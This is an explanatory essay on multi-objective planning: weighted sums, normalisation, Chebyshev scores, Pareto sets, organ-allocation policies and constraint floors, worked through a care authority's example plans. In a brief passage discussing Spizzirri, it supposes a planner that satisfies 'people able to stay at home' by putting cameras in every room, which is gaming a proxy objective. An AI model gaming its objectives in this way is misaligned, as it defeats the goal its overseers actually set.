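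Assuming that a correct rate exists is also not always enough to rank the plans. Suppose the authority thinks it equally likely that a life-year is worth two people at home and that a person at home is worth two life-years. It scores each plan at both rates and takes the average. If it measures everything in people at home, A scores 210 at the first rate and 60 at the second, an average of 135, while C averages 112.5. If it measures everything in life-years, C averages 135 and A averages 112.5, although the plans and probabilities are the same. To rank the plans, the authority has to decide which good's value to hold fixed while the other varies, and assuming that a correct rate exists doesn't settle that choice.

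The objection does show that people lose something when a choice is made, whether or not anyone sets a rate for the trade-off. An authority that chooses C can record that it gave up 90 life-years to keep 90 more people at home, and explain why. Residents can then challenge the decision, and nobody has to claim that the two amounts were equal in value or that the next decision should follow the same rate.

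## Weighted sums and other single scores

An authority can score its plans without claiming that the score is correct. Most planners that face several objectives use a weighted sum, which Khouadjia, Schoenauer and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Objective AI Planning*, describe as the easiest and most common method. For the care authority, the formula is:

score = w × life-years + (1 − w) × people at home

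The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5, plans A and C score 55, B scores 50 and D scores 45.

### A weight is an exchange rate

One more life-year raises the score by w, and one fewer person at home lowers it by 1 − w. The score therefore stays the same if w/(1 − w) people have to leave their homes for each life-year gained. That is one person at w = 0.5 and four at w = 0.8.

A weight's effect depends on the units in which the good is measured, though people often read it as the good's importance. Suppose the authority starts counting life in months and leaves both weights at 0.5. Plan A now scores 605, B 325, D 292.5 and C 110. The plans haven't changed, but a year of life now counts as much as twelve people at home instead of one. To restore the old ranking, the authority would have to divide the weight on life by 12. Residents who hear that health and independence "each count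 for half" therefore can't tell how much of one the authority would give up for the other.

The usual remedy is to normalise the measures, that is, put them on a common range. The authority could give the worst plan on each measure a 0 and the best a 1. The scores are then the same whether time is measured in years or months. With equal weights, A and C each score 0.5 and B scores 0.44.

Normalising still sets an exchange rate, but the rate now depends on the range of the plans being compared. The plans range from 10 to 100 on both measures, so 90 life-years count as much as 90 people at home. Bringing back plan E, the dominated plan with 50 life-years and 5 people at home, widens the range for people at home to 95. Each person then counts for slightly less, and A beats C by 0.53 to 0.50.

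Fixed limits, like those in the Human Development Index, would prevent this. If the scales ran from 0 to 200 life-years and from 0 to 100 people, C would beat A by 0.525 to 0.3, with or without plan E. But whoever chose 200 would have decided that one person at home counts as much as two life-years. Khouadjia and colleagues suggest estimating unknown limits by optimising each measure separately. The resulting limits show how much of each good is achievable, but that isn't evidence of what the good is worth.

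### Why no weights select plan B

Plan B seems a natural compromise, but no weighted sum of the two figures selects it. With weight w on life-years, the scores are:

A = 100w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 90w

C = 10w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 90w

B = 50w + 50(1 − w) = 50

The scores of A and C always add up to 110, so the larger is never below 55. B scores 50 whatever the weight.

Geometrically, each plan is a point, with life-years on one axis and people at home on the other. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The plan with the highest weighted sum is the last point the line touches as it slides outwards. That point is always on the edge of the convex hull, the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The band runs straight from A to C through (55, 55), and B is inside it.

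B would have to provide more than 55 of each good to win. Even at 56 of each, it would win only for weights between about 0.49 and 0.51.

The authority loses nothing by missing B if it can mix the other plans. If it could run A in half its area and C in the other half, and each had half its full effect, the mixture would yield 55 of each good and dominate B. Tossing a coin between A and C also gives 55 of each on average, but the residents would still get one of the two lopsided plans.

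Diminishing returns can also remove the problem. In the earlier example of a budget split between health and independence, the possible results form a curve that bulges outwards, so every split is best for some weights.

In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tested both shapes with two costs to minimise. On a curve that bulged away from the ideal of zero cost, all 99 weights tested led to one of the two ends. The balanced point had a cost of about 0.56 on each measure, for a total of 1.12, while the total at each end was 1. On a curve that bulged towards the ideal, the weighted sum could find compromises, but Frommann's formula for this curve implies that any weight below 0.25 or above about 0.73 still leads to an end. A moderate change in the weights can therefore have either no effect or a large one.

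### Scores that can select B

Other formulas do select B, because they make different judgements about when more of one good can replace another.

| Score | A | B | C | D | What makes up for a loss in one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55 | 50 | 55 | 45 | A gain in the other, always at the same rate |
| Smaller of the two figures | 10 | 50 | 10 | 45 | Nothing, if that good has the smaller figure |
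| Product | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,025 | A gain in the other, but a larger one as the first good runs short |
| Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 45 | 25 | 45 | 27.5 | Nothing, if that good has the largest weighted shortfall |

Maximin selects the plan whose smallest figure is largest. It allows no substitution for the good in shortest supply, so a plan that gained a million life-years and kept 10 people at home would still score 10. It also ignores some clear improvements. A plan with 50 life-years and 80 people at home would only tie with B, though it dominates B, so the planner needs a way to break ties. Maximin compares amounts of two different goods directly, so the result depends on the units. If the authority counts life in months, C wins with a score of 100.

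The product allows substitution, but the rate depends on how much of each good a plan provides. At plan A, one more person at home raises the score as much as 10 more life-years. At plan C, it takes 10 more people at home to match one more life-year. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, but changing what counts as zero can. Suppose another 200 people will stay at home under every plan. If the authority counts them, A scores 21,000, B 12,500 and C 3,000, so A ranks first.

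The Chebyshev score, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, starts from an ideal point. Here that could be 100 life-years and 100 people at home, the best available figure for each. The authority multiplies each plan's shortfalls from the ideal by their weights and counts only the larger result:

score = the larger of w × (100 − life-years) and (1 − w) × (100 − people at home)

The plan with the lowest score wins, which is B for any w between about 0.36 and 0.64. With suitable weights, a Chebyshev score can select any undominated plan, though it needs a small extra term to break ties. Using this score means judging a plan to be as bad as its worst weighted shortfall. The result depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. If the authority aimed for 200 life-years instead of 100, A would win at equal weights.

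A sum can also select B if the authority first converts the figures, for example by taking their square roots. The totals are then about 13.2 for A and C, 13.4 for D and 14.1 for B. This score is an additive value function, which gives each good its own value curve and adds the resulting values. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) describes this as the most widely used and studied model of preferences. The conditions under which it can represent a ranking exactly are well understood. One is that the ranking is complete, which it isn't if A and C are incomparable.

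A few choices won't identify the right curves either, because infinitely many functions fit them. If the authority prefers B to A and C, both the product and the sum of square roots rank B first. But a plan that gains 400 life-years and keeps one person at home scores higher than B on the sum of square roots (21 to 14.1) and lower on the product (400 to 2,500).

An objective written in words still depends on these choices. Frommann also tested scores built from verbal rules with fuzzy logic, which lets a cost be partly "tolerable" and partly "undesirable". One rule made the result "tolerable" if both costs were near a chosen reference point. On the curve where the weighted sum failed, this rule always led to the same end of the curve. When he changed "tolerable" to "desirable" in the rule's conclusion, the selected points spread over almost the whole curve. He concludes that nobody should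 treat the choice of formula as a neutral numerical step.

### A faster planner for weighted maximums

Robot designers face the same limit when they trade path length against distance from obstacles. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) finds that weighted sums can miss useful compromises even in simple planning problems. It proposes minimising the largest weighted cost instead, which is a Chebyshev score with zero cost as the ideal.

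With a weighted maximum, the planner can no longer keep only the best partial plan for each state. Suppose one route to a doorway has taken 5 minutes and 1 unit of risk, and another has taken 3 minutes and 4 units. With equal weights, the second looks better because its largest cost is 4. But if the rest of the journey adds 1 minute and 5 units of risk, the first route ends with a largest cost of 6 and the second with 9, so the planner has to keep both. On a map made of separate points, finding the best weighted maximum is much harder than finding the best weighted sum. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large problem.

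Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, published a faster method in April 2026. It finds a rough path and then improves it repeatedly:

1. Remove a stretch of the path, for example the stretch with the highest cost or the most unbalanced costs.
2. Reconnect the ends with an ordinary weighted-sum search, using different weights from the ones the user chose.
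3. Score the whole new path by its largest weighted cost, using the user's weights.
4. Keep the new path if it is better, and occasionally even if it is worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

This works because a weighted sum can often find each stretch of a path even when it can't find the whole path.

They compared the method with an exact planner in simulations. The table gives average times. For the first two tests, it shows results from the largest maps. The error is how far the method's score was above the best possible score.

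| Test | Exact planner | New method | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two costs | 41.4 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 0.7% |
| Cluttered room, three costs | 84.5 seconds | 6.9 seconds | 2.7% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, three costs | 1,048.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 1.06% |

The new method was about 4.5, 12 and 380 times faster. Another test used 2,000 random sets of weights on two costs. The weighted sum found 15 different undominated paths, the exact planner found 69, and the new method found 52, which covered as wide a range of trade-offs as the exact planner's.

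Kalavadia and colleagues also prove that if a plan minimizes a weighted sum of n costs, its largest weighted cost is at most n times the lowest possible with the same weights. If the care authority treats shortfalls from 100 as costs, a weighted sum selects A or C. The largest weighted shortfall for either is 45, compared with 25 for B. This is 1.8 times as large, close to the limit of 2 for two costs.

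These tests involved distance, risk and height, and someone still had to supply the weights. The result weakens one practical reason for a care authority to settle for a weighted sum, but it doesn't help the authority choose the exchange rate.

### Money and points as measures of preference

In November 2026, the engineering researcher Rogier Wolfert published a general criticism of scores of this kind, *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*. Wolfert (2026) accepts that analysts may add up actual spending and look for the cheapest plan, but he objects to treating the total as a measure of what people prefer once it includes prices for safety, time or pollution.

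Converting everything into euros makes the amounts commensurable for accounting, but equal amounts need not matter equally. A euro may matter more to one person than to another, and a euro's worth of safety may matter more to someone than a euro's worth of cleaner air. If a plan brings one group a benefit of €1 million and costs another group €1 million, the total is zero, but the second group may still object to the plan. A single price can also hide disagreement about what counts as an improvement. In Wolfert's example, one manager wants a longer project to allow more time for the work and another wants a shorter one to bring in revenue sooner, so a fixed cost per day can't represent both preferences.

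Wolfert makes the same objection to points. Putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't establish that 0.1 points of cost matter as much as 0.1 points of safety. The scale and the weight together determine the trade-off, as they did when the authority switched from years to months.

He then argues that two common checks are no substitute for validating a score. The first is to show that the winning plan is undominated, or Pareto efficient. The plan with the highest weighted sum always passes this test if the weights are positive, because any plan that dominated it would score higher. The care authority's winning plan would pass whether the authority set the rate at one person at home per life-year or at twelve.

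The second check is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies the weights to see whether the winner changes. An analyst who tried every weight would find that B never wins. That isn't robust evidence against B, because it results from adding up the raw figures, a step the analyst never varied. The 25 random weightings in Fernández Salguero's simulated economy have a similar limitation. Sensitivity analysis can still show that a choice doesn't depend on the exact weight, which is useful when nobody can agree on one.

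Discarding dominated options can remove the best one if the measures are badly chosen. In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) constructed six small problems in which they knew everyone's preferences. In three of them, discarding dominated options removed the one with the highest combined preference, whichever direction they treated as an improvement on each measure, because a middle value was best. A resident might, for example, want two hours of help a day and dislike both none and ten. The authority can avoid the problem by measuring how well the hours suit each resident, since an option with the highest weighted total of people's preference scores can't be dominated on those scores. The result is therefore a stronger objection to using physical quantities as stand-ins for preferences than to dominance itself.

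### Testing Wolfert's common preference scale

Wolfert's alternative is to measure preferences first and combine them afterwards. Each person rates the possible levels of each measure from 0 to 100. The ratings can follow any curve, so someone can rate a middle value highest. The method excludes plans that anyone finds unacceptable on some measure, and then converts the ratings to a common scale, which Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, constructs as follows:

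z = (rating − average rating) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings of the available options are spread. The final score is a weighted sum of the z values, with weights for each measure and each person.

This does solve the problem with units. In Wolfert's example, someone is choosing between job A, which scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, and job B, which scores 20 and pays €45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6 and salary 0.4. A plain weighted sum favours job A if salaries are in euros and job B if they are in thousands of euros. Wolfert's method favours job B either way, giving it 0.2 and job A −0.2.

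However, the method also discards the size of the difference between the options. With only two options, the better one on each measure always gets a z value of 1 and the other gets −1. If job A paid €500,000, job B would still win with the same weights. Wolfert could reasonably reply that the person choosing should then give salary more weight. But to set that weight, the person would first have to decide how much growth the extra money was worth, so the common scale wouldn't have supplied the exchange rate.

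More surprisingly, a plan can lose because it improved. This happens with the care authority's four plans if ratings rise linearly with the number of life-years and people at home, and both measures have equal weight. A and C tie at about 0.117 each. If A is replaced with A+, the version with one more life-year, C wins by about 0.1205 to 0.1195. The extra life-year widens the spread of life-years, so each one counts for less, and this slightly outweighs the improvement.

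A fixed reference set of plans would prevent this reversal, but someone would have to choose the set, just as someone has to choose the limits of a normalised scale.

The method doesn't favour balance either, unless people's ratings do. If three options are rated (90, 10), (50, 50) and (10, 90) with equal weights, Wolfert's method gives a three-way tie, which he considers intuitive. Someone who thinks a severe shortage of either good is especially bad would disagree. They could make the middle option win by rating moderate amounts more highly, much as the square roots did for plan B.

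The more basic difficulty is that one of Wolfert's axioms requires preferences about different criteria to be on a common scale with equivalent units. People who believe in incommensurability deny that there is such a scale. Wolfert uses the standard deviation as the unit, but one standard deviation of health need not matter as much as one standard deviation of independence, for the same reason that 0.1 points of cost need not matter as much as 0.1 points of safety. The standard deviation only measures how much the available plans vary on a criterion. His method also gives each plan a single number, so it can't leave A and C unranked.

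Wolfert's criticism of existing scores is therefore stronger than his replacement for them. He counts a method as valid only if it produces a unique outcome that follows from people's preferences. If some plans are incomparable, no method, including his own, can always meet that standard.

### The case for weighted scores

An authority might still use a weighted sum as a working rule. It could give one life-year the same weight as one person at home until someone gives it a good reason to change, without claiming that the two are really worth the same.

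The first advantage of weighted sums is speed, because a planner can use the same shortcut as it does with a single objective. On problems about flying passengers between cities, Khouadjia and colleagues compared a planner that used seven different weightings with one that searched directly for undominated plans. The direct search did better with six passengers. With nine, the weighted sums found slightly more of the best trade-offs, though their other results were often further from the best.

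A weighted sum also makes decisions consistent. A shared rate would have prevented the waste between the authority's northern and southern offices. But one rate won't fit every case, so an authority that wants consistency also needs a way to make exceptions.

People can inspect a weighted sum. If the authority publishes its weights, units and scales, a resident can work out that the authority would give up one person's place at home for one life-year, and can object. The product is harder to challenge because its exchange rate between goods changes from plan to plan. The Human Development Index has the same drawback, and Ravallion had to rearrange its formula to find the exchange rates.

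These advantages don't make up for using the wrong formula. No set of weights on the raw figures will select plan B, even if the authority's members think it is the best plan. To choose it, they would have to change how the score values each amount of a good, or set the score aside and explain why.

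## Presenting the undominated plans

A planner can leave the exchange rate open and return the Pareto set instead of a single plan. The Pareto set contains every plan that no other available plan dominates. For the care authority, the planner would discard D, which B dominates, and return A, B and C. B is included even though it doesn't have the highest weighted sum of the two figures under any choice of weights. If A+, the version of A with one more life-year, became available, it would replace A.

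Finding the undominated plans among four finished ones takes only a few comparisons. A planner that builds plans from individual actions may face billions of combinations, so it has to discard most of them early.

### Searching with several costs

In multi-objective search, each action has a cost vector, which is a list with one cost for each objective. Suppose the authority wants to get a resident out of hospital and into suitable housing with a carer, and it wants to keep down both the days of waiting and the expense. Its own staff can adapt the resident's home in 6 days for £200. A fast contractor would take 2 days and charge £600, and a slow one would take 6 days and charge £500. The authority can then find a carer from its own list (4 days, £100) or through an agency (1 day, £400). The search goes as follows:

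1. Start with an empty plan that has taken 0 days and cost £0.
2. Extend a partial plan with each action that is possible next, and add that action's cost vector to the total. This gives three ways to reach the state in which the home is ready, at (6 days, £200), (2 days, £600) and (6 days, £500).
3. Compare the partial plans that reach the same state, and drop any that another one dominates. The slow contractor goes, because the authority's own staff are as quick and cheaper. The other two partial plans stay.
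4. Before extending a partial plan further, add a lower bound on what it will cost to finish. If a complete plan already dominates the result, drop the partial plan.
5. Stop when there are no partial plans left to extend.

The planner ends up with four plans, at (10 days, £300), (7 days, £600), (6 days, £700) and (3 days, £1,000). None dominates another.

The lower bound in step 4 saves the most work. Finding a carer takes at least 1 day and costs at least £100. Suppose the authority could also move the resident to a temporary flat, which takes 6 days and costs £700. Together these would take at least 7 days and cost at least £800. The plan that takes 7 days and costs £600 dominates that, so the planner can rule out the flat. The bound must never be higher than the true time or cost, or the planner might discard a plan that belongs in the set.

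Planners usually bound each objective separately. Geißer and colleagues point out that this ignores trade-offs, because the quickest way to finish may not be the cheapest. Suppose the flat takes 5 days and costs £500, and finding a carer takes either 4 days and £100 or 1 day and £400. Separate bounds combine the shorter time with the lower cost, giving a total of 6 days and £600. No complete plan dominates that total, so the planner has to keep exploring the flat. The real totals are 9 days and £600 or 6 days and £900, and complete plans dominate both. A bound that listed the two ways of finishing as separate vectors would have let the planner rule out the flat immediately.

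Geißer and colleagues developed several bounds of this kind. They got the best one overall by solving a simplified version of the task, which ignores some of the facts, and using all of its trade-offs as the bound. Some of their other bounds did not help enough to justify the extra computation.

Some multi-objective planners look for only one plan for each undominated combination of costs, which keeps the list shorter. Such a planner treats two plans that both take 7 days and cost £600 as interchangeable, even if only one provides a carer who speaks the resident's language. A Pareto set can therefore hide differences in unmeasured goods, just as a single score can.

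### Too many plans, too few comparisons

The size of the set varies a great deal. The project with ten tasks, where every hour saved costs £1, has 1,024 undominated plans. The problems Khouadjia and colleagues used, about flying passengers between cities, never had more than 17 undominated combinations, even with nine passengers. When they replaced total cost with the highest risk at any point in the plan, there were only three.

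When actions can vary continuously, there may be infinitely many trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf et al., 2026) presents a robot planner that divides the robot's possible states into small neighbourhoods. It keeps a few undominated partial paths in each neighbourhood, where an ordinary planner would keep only the best one. The result approximates the full set of trade-offs, and the user can make the approximation finer, but the search then takes longer.

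Another problem is that adding objectives makes it less likely that one plan dominates another. Suppose two plans are equally likely to be better on each measure, and the measures are independent. The chance that one plan dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two measures, 1 in 16 with five, 1 in 512 with ten, and about 1 in 537 million with 30. Real measures often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more common than this, but conflicts between measures make it rarer.

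An authority that tries to measure everything that matters will therefore find that dominance rules out very few plans. Suppose it adds a third measure, the number of residents who can come and go as they please, and D scores 46 while B scores 45. B no longer dominates D, even though D is worse on both original measures and better by only one resident on the new one.

Hasan, Cao Pinna and colleagues met this problem in a model of social and environmental planning, described in *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions* (2026). Their standard version has 100 policies and 30 targets. Each policy receives between 0 and 4 units of resources from a total budget of 300, and affects five targets on average. The effects can be helpful or harmful, and the program draws them at random because there is too little real data. The planner starts from a random allocation and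 changes one policy's resources by one unit at a time.

They report that with so many targets most comparisons by dominance end in a tie, and the search reaches a "deadlock". This happens because a policy in their model can help some targets and harm others. If a policy helps four targets and harms one, adding a unit makes one target worse and removing a unit makes four worse, so neither change dominates the original allocation. Under their standard settings, roughly 19% of effects are harmful, so a policy that affects five targets has only about a 35% chance of harming none of them. A planner that accepted only dominating changes would leave most such policies at their starting levels.

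Hasan and colleagues therefore went back to a weighted sum. Each target gets a performance score between 0 and 1 and a weight from 1 to 10, and the planner maximises the weighted average. This lets the search continue, but the weights in the simulations are random too. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the targets is subjective, and say it would require broad participation and regular review in practice.

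They also object that Pareto methods treat all objectives equally. This is a little misleading, because dominance doesn't weight the objectives. But it also ignores information about how important each objective is, which is a real loss if people have that information.

The deadlock affects planners that follow one allocation at a time. A planner that kept every undominated allocation could continue, but with 30 targets it would keep almost everything it found, which wouldn't help anyone choose. Dominance is most useful with a few measures, or after people have narrowed the options some other way.

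### A short list for a particular user

A planner can narrow the options by using what is already known about the person choosing. In *Planning with partial preference models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2009) consider a user who cares about how long a plan takes and what it costs. The user's exact trade-off is unknown, and the planner has only a probability for each possible weighting. Finding the whole Pareto set often takes too much computation, so the planner looks for a small selection of plans that is likely to include one the user would want.

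Integrated Convex Preference measures the quality of a selection of plans. It takes the score of the best plan in the selection under each possible weighting of the objectives, then averages these scores, giving more influence to the more probable weightings.

Suppose the care authority's planner treats every weight on life-years between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Offering only A gives an average score of 55. Offering both A and C gives 77.5, because C scores higher than A when the authority cares more about people staying at home. If the weight is known to be between 0.6 and 0.9, the planner needs to offer only A, which scores highest throughout that range.

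Nguyen and colleagues found that a planner that used the measure directly as it added each plan to the selection did better than one that sampled some weightings and looked for a good plan for each.

The method has two drawbacks for choices about welfare. First, adding B to A and C leaves the average at 77.5, because the measure uses weighted sums and B never has the highest one. The authority would never see B, even if its members would have preferred it. Second, the probabilities describe uncertainty about a trade-off that the user is assumed to have. If the authority has no settled exchange rate between health and independence, the planner has nothing to be uncertain about, and the probabilities have to mean something else, such as how many of the authority's members favour each rate.

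### Allocating donated livers

Planners have used Pareto sets for life-and-death decisions, including how far a donated liver should travel in the United States. Offering a liver over a wider area can get it to sicker patients and reduce differences between regions. It also means longer journeys, which cost more and can damage the liver.

In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated policies for distributing livers, using national records from 2010 and 2011. The records covered the patients on the waiting list, changes in their condition and the livers that became available. Doctors usually rank patients by a score called MELD, which is higher for patients who are more likely to die soon without a transplant. The policies came from seven schemes that combine urgency and distance in different ways.

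| Scheme | How distance affects a patient's place in the queue |
|---|---|
| Optimised districts | The planner groups the country's 58 local areas into districts, and patients in the donor's district have priority |
| Acuity circles | Three circles surround the donor's hospital, and closer patients come first within narrow bands of urgency |
| Broader two-circle | Similar, but with wider bands for the most urgent patients |
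| Concentric circles | Apart from the most critical cases, everyone in the inner circle comes before anyone further out |
| Population circles | The same, but each circle grows until it contains a set number of waiting patients |
| Continuous scoring | Patients lose points for each mile of distance |
| Rounded continuous scoring | The same, with distance rounded to the nearest 50 nautical miles |

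Each scheme has settings that the researchers could vary, such as the number of districts or the size of the circles. In continuous scoring, the formula for most patients is:

score = urgency − λ × distance

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles from the donor, and another has an urgency of 34 and is 400 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 29 and 30, so the sicker patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.02, they score 28 and 26, so the closer patient gets it instead. If λ is zero, distance does not affect the score. The researchers included a policy of this kind, called national sharing, for comparison, along with the 11-district policy then in force and several existing proposals.

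Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, reports that the study covered hundreds of policies. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated each policy 20 times and averaged the results. They recorded deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after transplant, as well as the number of transplants, how far the livers travelled and how many went by air. They measured geographic fairness by how much the typical urgency of patients receiving a liver varied between areas. They also broke down deaths and transplants by age, sex, race and area.

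They then plotted the outcomes against one another. The plots show which policies are dominated and, for the rest, how much of one outcome people would have to give up to improve another. The researchers left policy makers to choose among the remaining policies and decide, for example, how many deaths it would be worth accepting to make access more equal between regions.

The results depend on the simulation, so if one policy has slightly fewer deaths than another, and the gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs, it may only appear dominant by chance. A policy might also dominate another on deaths, distance and regional fairness but be worse for older patients, so anyone using a two-way plot to discard policies should check the other figures first.

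One of the group's largest improvements came from a new urgency score, not from choosing a different point on the curve. The score uses machine learning to predict whether a patient will die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. In simulations of the 11-district policy, replacing MELD with this score prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. A Pareto set contains the best trade-offs only among the policies considered, and a better measure of need can add better ones.

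Some of the same researchers later helped to design the national policy for donated lungs, which Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. The policy scores each patient by a weighted sum of points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance and medical features that make a match harder to find. Children and previous organ donors get extra points.

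Committees used to propose a policy, wait for the simulation and then try again. The kidney policy took a decade and well over 30 simulated options. The new method trains a fast model to predict the outcomes of any set of weights. A committee can then describe the outcomes it wants, and the program finds the weights that come closest to producing them.

The lung policy took effect on 9 March 2023. In simulations, the researchers projected that it would prevent 62 waiting-list deaths a year, a reduction of about 20%. The national transplant registry ran a separate simulation and projected 87, or about 40%. These projections differ enough to suggest that nobody can place a policy on the curve very precisely.

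The final policy is still a weighted sum that applies the same exchange rates to every patient. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) describes a similar score for livers. But the lung committee could see how different weights would affect death rates and access before choosing any. This is better than deciding in the abstract that distance should count for 10%, because a percentage means little until people know the units and the consequences.

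### Equal, incomparable or clearly ranked

If two plans are both in the Pareto set, neither dominates the other, but one may still be much better. They might also be equally good or incomparable.

Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake counts as a separate objective, neither option dominates, yet nobody would find the choice difficult. The care authority could face a less extreme case. Suppose plan F gains 101 life-years and keeps nobody at home. It belongs in the undominated set with A, B and C because it gains the most life-years. Most people would still think it worse than A, which gains one fewer life-year but keeps 10 people at home.

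The set doesn't show whether two plans are equally good or incomparable, either. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, so that adding an apple to either bundle would make the shopper prefer it. Another may still have no preference after the apple is added. Neither original bundle dominates the other for either shopper, so the two cases differ only in the shoppers' preferences.

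A planner that returns a Pareto set therefore shouldn't describe the plans in it as equally good. It also shouldn't treat the size of the set as a measure of how hard the choice is, since a set of 1,000 plans may contain one that everybody would pick.

### Does a Pareto set only postpone the problem?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that it does. An AI system can keep a set of undominated options for as long as it likes, but it eventually has to act on one of them. Spizzirri thinks it then has three choices, all of them bad:

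- It can apply an implicit weighting, which brings back the common measure that the set was supposed to avoid.
- It can pick arbitrarily, which gives up the claim that its choice follows human values.
- It can ask a person every time, which is too slow for many systems. It also leaves open whether what the person chose is what they ought to have chosen.

One of his examples is a system that moderates online content and has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Nobody could look through a set of options for every post.

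Spizzirri is right that a Pareto set doesn't settle which plan to choose, and a planner that has to act alone needs a further rule. But his three choices are not all as bad as he suggests. If the authority picks C over A, an observer can infer a minimum exchange rate from the choice, but the authority doesn't have to believe that any rate is correct. An arbitrary choice between A and C can be reasonable if they are incomparable, and it is still better than using a method that might return D. Picking at random from the whole set would be reckless, because the set may contain plans like F. Someone has to remove the clearly worse plans first, and checking for dominance isn't enough to identify them.

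Asking people is also more practical when they choose a policy instead of deciding each case. The lung committee made one set of choices that now covers every patient on the waiting list. Spizzirri could reply that the policy is then a fixed weighting, which will apply to cases the committee never considered. This is a good reason to keep the policy open to revision, and Spizzirri's main objection is to objectives that stop being revised. He adds that a system can change what its own objectives mean. If the authority's planner kept people at home by putting cameras in every room, "people able to stay at home" would no longer be a good proxy for independence, and a Pareto set that used it would be misleading.

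Postponing the exchange rate also has a benefit, because people can make a better decision once they know what the options are. Removing dominated plans is the easy part. The authority can reject D without settling anything about health and independence, and if it plans for its northern and southern offices together, it can find the combinations of choices that waste both. For the plans that remain, it can work out what each step towards independence would cost:

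| Change of plan | Life-years given up | More people at home | Life-years given up per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| B to C | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |
| A to C | 90 | 90 | 1 |

These rates come from the available plans, much as Kantorovich's shadow prices come from a factory's machines and its objective. They show how many life-years the authority would have to give up to keep another person at home, but not whether that would be worth it. If asked for an exchange rate in advance, the authority might have said "about one for one", without knowing that this would rule out B and leave A and C tied. With the table in front of them, its members might agree to give up 1.25 life-years per person to move from A to B, because A keeps so few people at home. They might then refuse to give up 0.8 life-years per person to move from B to C, even though the rate is lower, because C gains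 so few life-years.

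## Floors, limits and priority orders

The care authority's members might reject plan A because it keeps too few people at home, and plan C because it gains too few life-years. Both objections imply a minimum, which the members can set without an exchange rate between the two goods. The authority can write these minimums into the objective as floors, which a plan must reach before the planner optimises anything else.

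### Setting a floor

Suppose the authority sets a floor of 40 for each good. Plans B and D meet the floors, but A and C do not. B dominates D, so B wins under any rule that rewards more of either good. The floors also rule out plan F, the undominated plan that keeps nobody at home.

The exact level of the floor may not matter much, because any floor from 11 to 50, applied to both goods, selects B from the original four plans. Members who disagree about whether the minimum should be 20 or 45 can still agree on the plan. No choice of weights on the two figures would have selected B.

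No plan meets a floor of 55 on both goods, so the planner needs a rule for infeasible cases. It could choose the plan with the smallest total shortfall, which is B, but adding missing life-years to missing places at home brings back an exchange rate between them. It could instead drop the floor the authority considers less important. Dropping the independence floor leaves only A, and dropping the health floor leaves only C. Or the planner could report that no plan passes and let people reconsider, which seems best when there is time.

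A floor protects a good only up to that level. In the earlier budget example, a planner that maximises health with a floor of 30 for independence will spend exactly 30 on independence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still applies, with the floor as the new lower bound. If nobody thought to set a floor for a good, that good has no protection.

Floors also make the search harder. In the hospital discharge example, the authority's own staff could adapt the resident's home in 6 days for £200, and a fast contractor could do it in 2 days for £600. Suppose the resident must be home with a carer within 6 days, as cheaply as possible. A planner that keeps only the cheapest partial plan within the limit keeps the authority's staff and drops the contractor. Arranging a carer takes at least one more day, so the planner wrongly reports that no plan exists. Using the contractor and a carer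 from the authority's list would have taken 6 days and cost £700. Razzaq and colleagues describe the same failure in robot planners that keep one path per neighbourhood, and their own planner avoids it by keeping several.

### Limits on averages

When outcomes are uncertain, planners often put the limit on an average. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write as:

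maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is a policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the highest cost the designer will accept. A floor fits this form if the cost is the number of people who can't stay at home.

Many methods solve the problem by turning the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The planner looks for the policy with the highest L. If that policy's average cost is over the limit, the planner raises the multiplier λ, and if it is under, the planner lowers λ, though never below zero. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Once λ settles, it is a shadow price like Kantorovich's, equal to the extra reward the planner could obtain if the limit were one unit looser.

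Suppose the authority wants as many life-years as possible on average, subject to an average of at least 40 people at home, and is willing to draw lots between plans. The best policy is to choose A with a chance of 2/3 and C with a chance of 1/3:

people at home = (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 100) = 40

life-years = (2/3 × 100) + (1/3 × 10) = 70

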